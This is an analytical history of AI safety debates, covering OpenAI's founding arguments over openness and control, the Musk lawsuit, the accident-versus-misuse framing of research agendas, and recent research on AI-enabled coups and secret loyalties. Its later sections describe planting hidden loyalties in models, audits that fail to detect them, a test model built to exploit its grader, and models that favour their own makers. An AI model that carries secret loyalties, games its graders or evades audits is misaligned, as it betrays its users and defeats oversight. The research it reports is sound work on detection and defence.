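On 2 January 2016 an unidentified correspondent sent Musk a link to the Slate Star Codex essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever answered within the hour and offered little counter-argument. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happened and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building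 AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Sharing was still right for now, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup".

Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. OpenAI was partly open about its change of mind. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, telling a *Wired* fact-checker that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI had promised in its founding announcement to spread AI itself, but in the mission statement it published when it had about 60 staff, it promised to spread AGI's *benefits* as widely as possible.

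The change helps against Dr. Amoral but gives up the protection against Dr. Evil. In his draft for *Wired*, Brockman still argued that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep one bad actor in check. If a laboratory keeps its science to itself and succeeds, it will have the most capable agent, and everyone else must rely on its promise to share. It then matters a great deal who runs the laboratory, and by 2017 the founders were quarrelling over who should run OpenAI.

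### "An AGI dictatorship"

In February 2016 Brockman asked Musk how much to pay new researchers, and Musk told him to offer more. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence that Hassabis held such a philosophy. That April Musk said the founders had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling AI's power.

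OpenAI's need for money made its founders confront the question of who would control AGI. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would eventually take under $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", which is hard to reconcile with a world of equally capable agents. Donations were unlikely to cover the hardware, so the founders discussed setting up a for-profit company. According to notes that Shivon Zilis, their go-between, sent to Musk in August, Brockman and Sutskever had one seemingly non-negotiable condition, that no single person could have absolute control of AGI.

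OpenAI (2024) published the rest of the negotiation in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors, and the other three seats would go to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members, and at 16 he would have a quarter of the votes. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once Musk had filled his four seats, any two of his appointees could have stopped the board from growing and kept him in control for as long as he liked.

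On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email to Musk and Altman. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI. Sutskever and Brockman feared that he would keep control when the time came, "despite current intent to the contrary". The same warning had appeared in the LessWrong post about people who might create unFriendly AI "halfway on purpose". Sutskever and Brockman also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from raising the question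 of control earlier.

OpenAI chose these emails to defend itself against Musk, so the selection is not neutral. But the doubts about Altman, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, were awkward for the company he now ran. That makes it more likely that the email is a fair record of what the two men believed.

Musk answered the same day that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Musk left as co-chair in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company, controlled by the non-profit, with a cap on its investors' profits.

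In November 2023 the non-profit's board tested that control by dismissing Altman, a decision prompted by the concerns of Sutskever and others. Employees and investors protested, and Altman returned within days under a new board. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not prevent his return.

### The lawsuit

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charitable purpose he had given money for, and he asked for damages and for Altman's removal from the board. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

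On 18 May, after about two hours' discussion, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Fortune, 2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding (OPB, 2026). She had made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

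Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact, not law (Tom's Hardware). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Musk's company xAI is also appealing the dismissal of a separate trade-secret suit (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

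A victory for Musk might have forced OpenAI to keep its founders' promises, but it would not have settled who ought to control an AGI. By then, Musk was also running one of OpenAI's competitors.

### Whether OpenAI made the race worse

The founders of OpenAI disagreed with Yudkowsky, who had told Hibbard in 2003 that there was "nothing to fight over". They feared an AI dictator, a danger that the Friendly AI writers had ranked second. This fear led them to start the laboratory and donors to fund it, and it later divided the founders.

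OpenAI's founding also made researchers more expensive. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. After failing to get control of OpenAI, Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had restructured because it had to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion that March.

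Alexander predicted that published plans would let careless builders set the pace. OpenAI's history is a poor test of this, because within weeks the founders had agreed that they would eventually stop sharing. His more general fear, that competition for speed would push aside every other value, looks much better founded. He believed, from talking to people in the field, that several Dr. Amorals had already started that race, and he read OpenAI as "an act of desperation" by someone trying to be Dr. Good.

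The founders' defence is that Google would have gone ahead without them. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's own AI group, Google Brain, had around 100,000 graphics chips, over 150 times as many as OpenAI. If nobody had challenged Google, everyone else might have had to rely on its managers' good intentions. A careful competitor could also set an example. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race that stayed close until the end. He wanted OpenAI to keep the other laboratories honest. In the same email he proposed a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017.

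OpenAI probably sped up the race by bidding up salaries, buying ever more computing power and giving Google a serious rival. Someone who mainly fears accidents will see only a loss in that, because a leader without a close rival has more time for testing, but someone who mainly fears a dictator may think the lost time was worth it. Whether it was depends on how likely Hassabis or his employers were to abuse a monopoly, and the only argument Musk made against them in his February 2016 email was the phrase about one mind ruling the world.

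## How the division entered research agendas, 2014 to 2026

While OpenAI's founders argued about who would control AGI, most of the researchers planning technical safety work asked whether anyone could control it. Bostrom had considered the two questions together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the principal–agent problem from economics. For example, someone who hires an agent to find a house can't easily tell whether the agent looked at enough houses, and the agent, who won't live there, mainly wants the fee.

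A commentary from IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, sets out the two versions of the problem in Bostrom's book. In one, wealthy backers or a government hire engineers to build an AI and need them to act in their employers' interests. In the other, which Bostrom called the control problem, the people running the project need the AI itself to pursue the goals they choose. He thought employers already knew roughly how to deal with disloyal engineers. They could check people's backgrounds, track every change to the code and have several people monitor the work independently, though a project in a close race might skimp on these precautions. Nobody had comparable methods for a disloyal superintelligence, so he devoted the chapter to the control problem.

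In both versions, the sponsor is the one who might be betrayed, and Bostrom did not add a version in which the sponsor betrays everyone else. A general who hires loyal engineers and gets an obedient superintelligence has solved both problems, but the rest of the world may be in serious trouble. Bostrom had described this possibility in his 2002 paper on existential risks, but the chapter was about how a project could get what it wanted.

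LessWrong's reading group discussed the chapter in *Superintelligence 13*. A political scientist complained that other commenters kept writing "we" and "us" and assuming that all AI designers would behave in similar, benign ways. "Rogue nation-states will be able to hire technical talent", the commenter wrote, adding that arms races can get out of hand even if no participant is a rogue. Most other comments were about how to weaken an AI or notice early that it had become dangerous.

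By January 2017 Bostrom was presenting governance as a separate task. In a set of slides, Bostrom (2017) said that people could make a good outcome more likely by solving intelligence, "scalable control" and the AI governance problem. He listed eleven technical topics, including how to make an AI accept correction. On governance, he discussed openness, which he said would reduce the front-runner's lead.

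### Accidents with a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, drew up one of the best-known lists of technical problems. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was then at Google's AI group, Google Brain, and his co-authors came from there, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they described as cases where a designer had some objective in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

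- Side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking. The designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- Scalable oversight. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can't ask somebody about every object.
- Safe exploration. It should try out new ways of mopping, but not on an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift. What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

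The army's tank detector in Yudkowsky's 2006 draft, which had learned to recognise the weather, is a case of distributional shift.

The designers of the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" always want a clean office. If somebody builds a robot to injure office workers and it does so, the injuries are not an accident. Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues listed "abuse" among several related topics, such as privacy, fairness and policy, and said that research on all of them had "both urgency and great promise". They did not claim that people who build harmful systems were rare or unimportant. Their example of abuse was a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into websites, which makes the criminal a developer. But the entry on abuse is one line long, with a footnote and a single citation, to an open letter about autonomous weapons.

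### Builders who mean harm

In *Unethical Research* (2016), Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy wrote that researchers had published hundreds of papers on making AI safe but, as far as they knew, nothing on how somebody might design a malevolent AI. They compared the situation with computer security, where experts publish attacks so that others can build defences. They said they had left out any non-obvious details that would help an attacker exploit problems that could not be fixed quickly.

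Pistono and Yampolskiy claimed only to be the first to publish on how someone might make an AI to harm or dominate others. Joy, Bostrom and Hibbard had all warned years earlier about people who might use AI that way.

They named eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try. Seven are mainly self-interested: militaries seeking dominance, governments that want to control people or bring down other governments, corporations after a monopoly, "villains" who want to take over the world, hackers, criminals, and safety researchers who build a dangerous AI to protect their own funding. Three are malicious: doomsday cults, psychopaths who want to get into the history books, and depressed people seeking "suicide by AI". The last kind, people who deny that AI is risky and ignore precautions to prove it, is careless. The militaries, governments and corporations could plausibly build AGI first,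 unlike Yudkowsky's terrorists.

Pistono and Yampolskiy argued that secrecy and a lack of expert oversight would help such a project, and they called OpenAI's founding "a promising step in the right direction". They also saw that published code might help people turn a safe AI into a dangerous one, and they left the question open. Scott Alexander had raised a similar objection a few months earlier.

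Yampolskiy ranked the dangers in the opposite order to Yudkowsky. In The Conversation's *Fighting malevolent AI*, he called deliberately dangerous AI the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against. One of his reasons was that a malevolent project is as likely as any other to make engineering mistakes, so it brings both dangers. That is a good reason to think one malevolent project is worse than one careless one, but it does not show that malevolent projects will do more harm in total, because there may be far fewer of them.

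Two years later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. They wrote that AI safety research dealt with unintended harm, while they would deal with people who use AI to cause harm on purpose. The report's 26 authors included Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems* and so had written about both subjects, in separate documents.

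Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use broadly, as anything intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They considered misuse by organisations as well as individuals, and discussed states that use AI for surveillance, repression and propaganda. A government that builds its own AI to watch its citizens falls within this definition. But Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and put human-level AI outside their main scope.

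As a result, neither document covered the case of the general with an obedient superintelligence. The growing literature on AI much more capable than people dealt with builders who meant well, and the report that dealt with builders who had bad aims covered only the next five years.

### Aligned with whom

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, published a definition of alignment that many researchers still use. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, he wrote that an AI is aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". His model was a human assistant who tries hard to be helpful. If the assistant buys apples because they wrongly think H likes them, when H prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned.

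Christiano knew his definition was narrower than some others. He wrote that it covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not "figuring out which thing is right". He wanted a separate name for the narrower problem because he thought that it included the urgent part and that the rest would probably need quite different techniques. He had earlier called it the control problem, following Bostrom.

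In Christiano's definition of alignment, H, the person the AI is trying to help, can be anybody. An AI that tries to help a dictator stay in power is aligned with the dictator, though Yudkowsky would not have called it Friendly. The definition makes the limits of technical success much easier to see, because anyone who hears that an AI is aligned can ask whom it is aligned with. Distinguishing "aligned" from "Friendly" would have helped people on LessWrong who argued in 2012 about whether a selfish owner's AI counted as Friendly.

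DeepMind's agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), started from the similar question of how to create agents that act "in accordance with the user's intentions". The word "user" also covers a military that uses AI, although it suggests a customer with a chatbot or a household robot.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argued in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, but that aligned AGI would also create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They thought good governance was especially important for reducing the risk of misuse. They also argued that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, although some approaches need not. Yudkowsky's 2004 answer about terrorists had assumed that no such techniques existed.

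### A third category

In February 2019, the AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become "a prevailing approach in the field". They thought this division made people look only at the last step before a disaster. Analysts look for a bad person to stop when they study misuse, and for an engineer who could have been more careful when they study accidents.

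Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to look at "structure" too, meaning the incentives and competition that push people towards dangerous choices. One of their examples was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

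*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) similarly compared three of the five problems from 2016 with real cases to find what the existing frameworks had missed.

The structural view covers Hanson's story about the all-powerful ring, in which nobody is malicious and nothing malfunctions. It covers a self-interested developer less well, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe reserved the category mainly for cases where changing one person's behaviour would make little difference. If a ruler wants an AI to keep him in power for life, changing what he wants would make a very large difference.

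Researchers also disagreed about whether to call the harm a careless developer causes an accident. In a discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant read it as saying that much, perhaps most, of the danger comes from negligence. On this reading, a company that releases a system it has good reason to think is unsafe does not intend a disaster, but "accident" sounds too innocent. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about the word, pointing out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

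### Where the developer is now

Shah was later the first author of Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan sorted the dangers into four areas. Suppose the head of an AI company orders his engineers to train a model that will help him take over a government, and the model does what he wants. The table compares his project with the definition of each area.

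| Risk area | Definition | The company head's project |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI cause harm "against the intent of the developer". | The developer intends the harm. |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. | The AI does what the developer intends. |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm that neither it nor the developer expected. | Both expect the result. |
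| Structural risks | Many parties cause harm together, and changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented it. | The company head could prevent it by changing his mind. |

Shah and colleagues used the developer's intent as the standard for judging everyone else's, so a developer with bad aims falls outside all four areas. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, uses much the same scheme. There, misalignment means an AI acts against the developer's intent, and accidents happen "despite developers having good intentions".

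Shah and colleagues wrote that their areas were neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and that technical work was only half of the picture, with governance "equally if not more important". Their plan was also for one company, and few companies publish plans to guard against their own chief executives. Some of the plan's security measures would help against a rogue employee. One is to limit how many people can access a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone needs to run a copy) without someone else's approval. That would make it harder for one engineer to steal or alter a model, but it would do much less to stop the people who decide who gets approval.

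The company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for models with dangerous abilities, rests on the same assumption. As Shah and colleagues described it in 2025, staff first test whether a model could help someone do severe harm. If it could, they train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, restrict some abilities to vetted users and protect the weights from theft. Then they try to misuse it themselves. If they fail, they have some reason to think an outsider would fail too, though they allow for an outsider who tries harder. All of these steps guard against misuse by outsiders, while the company keeps the unrestricted model and does the vetting.

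Shah and colleagues wrote in the plan that techniques to "align models to arbitrary training targets" would help governments regulate AI, since a regulator could then specify how a model should behave. A dictator could use the same techniques to make a model follow his wishes.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, malicious use means that someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm. Read literally, this includes developers. But the four sections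 on malicious use deal with criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, and the sections on systemic risks deal with jobs and human autonomy. None of these sections is about developers' aims, even though India's technology minister wrote in a foreword that the report also looked at "concentration of power".

The writing group knew about the omitted subject, since it included Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI-enabled coups. Bengio and colleagues had also narrowed the report since the first edition to leave some subjects to a new United Nations scientific panel.

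Bengio also co-chairs that panel. When it released its preliminary report in July 2026, he said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). One sentence in a press release is too little evidence to draw much from the word "users", but Bengio had earlier put malicious developers first. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, written in the months after ChatGPT appeared, he argued under the heading "Genocidal Humans" that the fastest route to a rogue AI was for someone with the skills and the means to build it in order to destroy humanity.

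Yudkowsky had always replied that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. Bengio agreed that such people are rare, but he was imagining a recipe that anybody could follow. Suppose only one person in a million would build a world-destroying AI if they could. If a hundred people could build it, the chance that at least one would is about 1 in 10,000; if a million could, the chance is about 63 per cent. Yudkowsky's point was reasonable for a world with a few expert teams, but it weakens as building AI gets easier, a trend he himself predicted in 2001.

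Bengio's post covers malicious and careless developers much better than self-interested ones. He discusses militaries and companies, but mainly because their AIs might do something terrible that nobody ordered.

### How much work goes into each

Good figures on how researchers divide their time are hard to find. In 2016 Yampolskiy estimated that about 100 of the world's roughly 10,000 AI researchers were working full-time on how to deal with failures in AI systems with many skills. He said very few people were studying malevolent AI, as he was. He gave no method, and the round numbers may be guesses. They are also ten years old, from when the field was tiny.

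Page counts give a rough idea of how recent authors divided their attention. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan has about 38 pages on how to address misalignment and about 14 on misuse. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has the opposite emphasis, with about 26 pages on malicious use, 13 on malfunctions and 12 on systemic risks. A long section may only mean that a subject has a large literature, and page counts don't measure funding. But they do show that researchers have not simply ignored human malice in favour of faulty machines, although both documents leave out the rogue developer.

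### Whether the early writers caused this

Some evidence suggests that Yudkowsky and his allies set the builders' motives aside and that later researchers followed them.

Amodei and colleagues cited Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and several papers from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. DeepMind's 2018 agenda built on problem definitions by Christiano and by Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, who had both worked at MIRI. Christiano took the phrase "control problem" from Bostrom, who had posted to the Extropians list.

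Some of the same people also appear throughout. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, commented in detail on *Concrete Problems* in 2016 and co-wrote DeepMind's plan in 2025. Dafoe, who proposed the structural view in 2019, also co-wrote the 2025 plan, which defines structural risks in nearly the same way. This is good evidence that authors can carry a category from one document to the next.

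But Yudkowsky's chapter is only one of 170 references in *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and colleagues cited it as an example of concern about the long-term effects of powerful AI, then said that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than theirs and noted that it had paid little attention to modern machine learning. They traced parts of their subject to other sources, including a 1994 paper on how to stop robots from harming people and an AI problem dating from 1969.

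Amodei and colleagues also didn't use Yudkowsky's argument that a builder's intentions hardly matter while value specification remains unsolved. If this argument had persuaded them to leave out bad builders, they would probably have included some version of it in their reasons. They said instead that they had chosen problems "ready for experimentation today". A student with a computer can test whether a simulated robot avoids a vase, but has no similar test for whether a chief executive will abuse his power.

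*Concrete Problems* also cites Hibbard, but for a technical paper on how to define an AI's goals, not for his political warnings. Researchers who wanted problems they could work on took the technical ideas from both sides of the old quarrel and set aside the politics.

Reading the early writers evidently did not commit later researchers to the same order of priorities. Yampolskiy and Pistono knew the Friendly AI literature well and cited both Yudkowsky and Hibbard, yet Yampolskiy decided that deliberate harm was the greater danger.

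Money is another plausible explanation. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI employed many of the people who wrote these agendas, and a company has little reason to pay for research that treats its own managers as the threat. Shah and colleagues defined misuse as one would expect a company's staff to define it. But some of the work had outside funding, including Christiano's, which had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Academics led the 2018 report on malicious use, and it too left out human-level AI. The International AI Safety Report's writers had full control over its contents, but governments commissioned it, and a government may be as reluctant as a company to be listed as a threat. The pattern fits the idea that funders discouraged the subject, but none of these documents shows a funder doing so.

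Researchers may also have avoided politics because it looked hopeless. Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside partly because such risks are "much harder for an AI developer to address" and often require new norms or institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more political work but admitted that no international authority could enforce a solution. Yudkowsky had been similarly pessimistic in 2001 about Joy's call for relinquishment. Later researchers may have learned this pessimism from him, but they could also have reached it independently by following climate negotiations.

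The nanotechnologists of the Foresight Institute separated accidents from deliberate harm before the Singularity Institute existed, and airlines and nuclear regulators also separate them. People therefore didn't need Yudkowsky to make the distinction.

The evidence suggests that the early discussion had a modest influence on later research agendas. The evidence is strong that it shaped their vocabulary, and fairly strong that it helped form the small community that worried about AGI before most AI researchers did. Without that community, the agendas of 2016 to 2018 might have come years later. There is much less evidence that the early argument for setting the rogue-developer problem aside caused anyone to leave bad developers out. The availability of experiments is a better explanation, because Amodei and colleagues gave it as their reason. Employers' interests are also a likely contributor,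 but are less well documented. If Yudkowsky had spent 2004 warning people about generals, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably still have focused on accidents in 2016, though it might have said more about abuse.

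## The developer as a threat: AI-enabled coups and secret loyalties, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on the risk that presidents, generals or heads of AI companies could take over a country with an AI that works exactly as they intend. Most research agendas had left such people out, though Bostrom had raised the possibility in 2002 and Hibbard had warned about it for years. The report examines how someone could carry out such a coup and how others could prevent it.

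### Why a coup needs people

Episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast interview with Davidson about the report, starts with how to stage a coup without AI. The main difficulty is that so many people have to go along with it. Soldiers have to seize buildings, officials have to carry out the new government's orders, and everyone else has to keep working. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a plot against Mikhail Gorbachev, but their troops did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

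The need for helpers also makes plots hard to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who learns of a plot independently has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs five people would then have a 59 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs fifty would have about a 0.5 per cent chance.

Davidson and colleagues argued that AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader no longer has to win over the people who do it now. Large numbers would also stop being a safeguard, because officers each decide whether to obey, while copies of one AI system will mostly make the same decision. Whether those copies resist a plotter would then depend on whether the developer had trained the system to refuse him or to obey him.

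### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues named three developments that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce that openly obeys whoever is in charge. Soldiers in many countries swear to uphold a constitution and have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. A government that replaces them with machines must decide whose orders the machines will follow, and the head of state is an obvious choice. Nobody would have to hide the machines' obedience to that person, because it would be part of the official design.

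A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. The head of an AI company might sell systems that seem to work for their buyers but would serve him in a crisis. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so they could pass the loyalty on. If an army bought its robots from this company, he could use them to seize power. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside, so he might not need many of the robots.

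The last is exclusive access, where only a few people in a company or government can use an AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. This matters most if AI improves very quickly, because a lead of a few months could mean a huge difference in ability. Yudkowsky's 2006 "first-mover effect" worked the same way, except that he did not put a person in charge of the winning AI.

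The coup could take several forms. Plotters could turn a country's military AI against its government. An elected leader could use AI to watch opponents and replace reluctant officials, removing the checks on his power one at a time. A company with a large enough lead could build its own factories and weapons until no army could stop it.

Davidson and colleagues proposed safeguards for both developers and governments:

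- Developers should publish rules under which their AI refuses to help with a coup, whoever asks, including their own executives.
- They should log how staff use the most powerful systems, and tightly restrict access to versions without the usual safeguards.
- They should audit their systems for secret loyalties.
- They should share powerful abilities with several independent institutions, so that no small group has them alone.
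- Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup.
- Legislatures as well as executives should have the technical staff to oversee AI projects.

Many of these rules would restrain the people who have to adopt them, and a chief executive planning a coup won't order an honest audit of his own work. The best answer is to adopt the rules early, while nobody knows who will control the strongest AI. At that stage, a chief executive who fears his rivals and a president who fears his successor both have a reason to accept limits. Like Yudkowsky's 2004 argument about Dennis, this reasoning won't persuade anyone who already expects to win.

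Scott Alexander objected to OpenAI in 2015 on the grounds that openness also helps careless and hostile people. His objection applies less strongly here, because Davidson and colleagues wanted to share only with several institutions.

A sceptic might also say that the plotters' opponents will have AI too. That is a good objection if many groups have AI of similar ability, but a much weaker one if the plotter is a president whose machines are the country's army.

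### Searching a model for hidden aims

If auditors could reliably find secret loyalties, a plotter would have a much harder time. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an early test of such audits, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. The model they tested secretly tried to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because the grader supposedly liked chocolate. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim.

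Three teams found the model's aim. They could study its weights and training data as well as exchange messages with it, while the fourth team could only exchange messages and failed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that simply asking the model never worked under realistic conditions. The three teams' success was encouraging, but it came from a single model whose odd habits showed up in ordinary answers, and a model that serves a politician might behave normally until the week of the coup.

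*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested far more cases, using 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which used another AI to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

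Two of the hidden behaviours are especially relevant to developers. Some models slightly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. Others gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely detected this favouritism in conversation, but with one of the tools it did so in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

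The auditors may be less capable than these results suggest. Ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues used some of the secretly loyal models to develop the tools. They also warned that narrow training like theirs can leave traces that are easier to find than if the model had acquired its aim another way. But the investigator was a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might do better.

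Lamerton and Roger built models with a narrower loyalty, which encouraged users to take extreme action on behalf of one politician in certain conversations and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. Some knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, while others also knew what triggered it. None of the fixed tests found the loyalty in either case. When the auditors knew which politician the model served, the highest success rate for any test on any model was 17 per cent.

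Auditors could test one suspect after another. Lamerton and Roger gave the example of using 20 test conversations to check one suspect with one possible trigger. At that rate, checking 100 suspects with 50 triggers each would take 100,000 conversations, and an auditor who had left the right person off the list would still find nothing.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* considers the natural response that researchers have already spent a decade studying AIs with hidden goals. Much of that work should apply to secret loyalties. Investigators even have an advantage here, because a secret loyalty must benefit somebody, and few people have both the means and a motive to install one. That gives investigators some initial suspects, which they would lack if an AI had acquired a strange goal by accident. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable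 Threat* calls this advantage a "distinct but tractable defensive foothold".

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they checked the training data by having another AI rate samples for how worrying they looked. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were planted. When about 3 per cent was planted, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. These numbers are tiny, but a single suspicious sample is enough to start an investigation. Such checks should help a company catch a spy or a disloyal employee, but they offer little protection against the head of the company, who could choose both the data and the people who check it.

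*Distill to Detect (2026)* describes a method that recovered a hidden preference in 28 of 30 audits, even after the model had been trained further on mathematics. The preferences in these experiments, such as a liking for owls or Fanta, were much simpler than loyalty to a person. Audits can also produce false positives. In about a quarter of the ordinary audit sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted.

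In *AI Integrity* (June 2026), Banerjee and Aarne judged all the defences they reviewed to be significantly underdeveloped. They thought that current models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on somebody's behalf in many situations, but might soon acquire both. They listed the main attackers as nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorists. A chief executive is presumably an insider, but most measures against insiders assume that the company's leaders want to catch them, so the person in charge is easy to overlook, as in the taxonomies of 2025.

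### Favouritism without a plot

Some models already favour the companies that made them, and it is hard to tell why. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were gentler about their own company's scandals than other companies' models were, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such pattern. xAI had the highest score, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (complete favouritism).

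One of the stories was about xAI's Grok, which had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Finke and Casper asked a later version of Grok how they should change their dealings with xAI in response. It answered that no changes were needed, because the episode was a "transient reasoning quirk" that the company had fixed. They chose this example because it was unusually favourable. A reader would probably notice nothing in most conversations, and only a large statistical test revealed the pattern.

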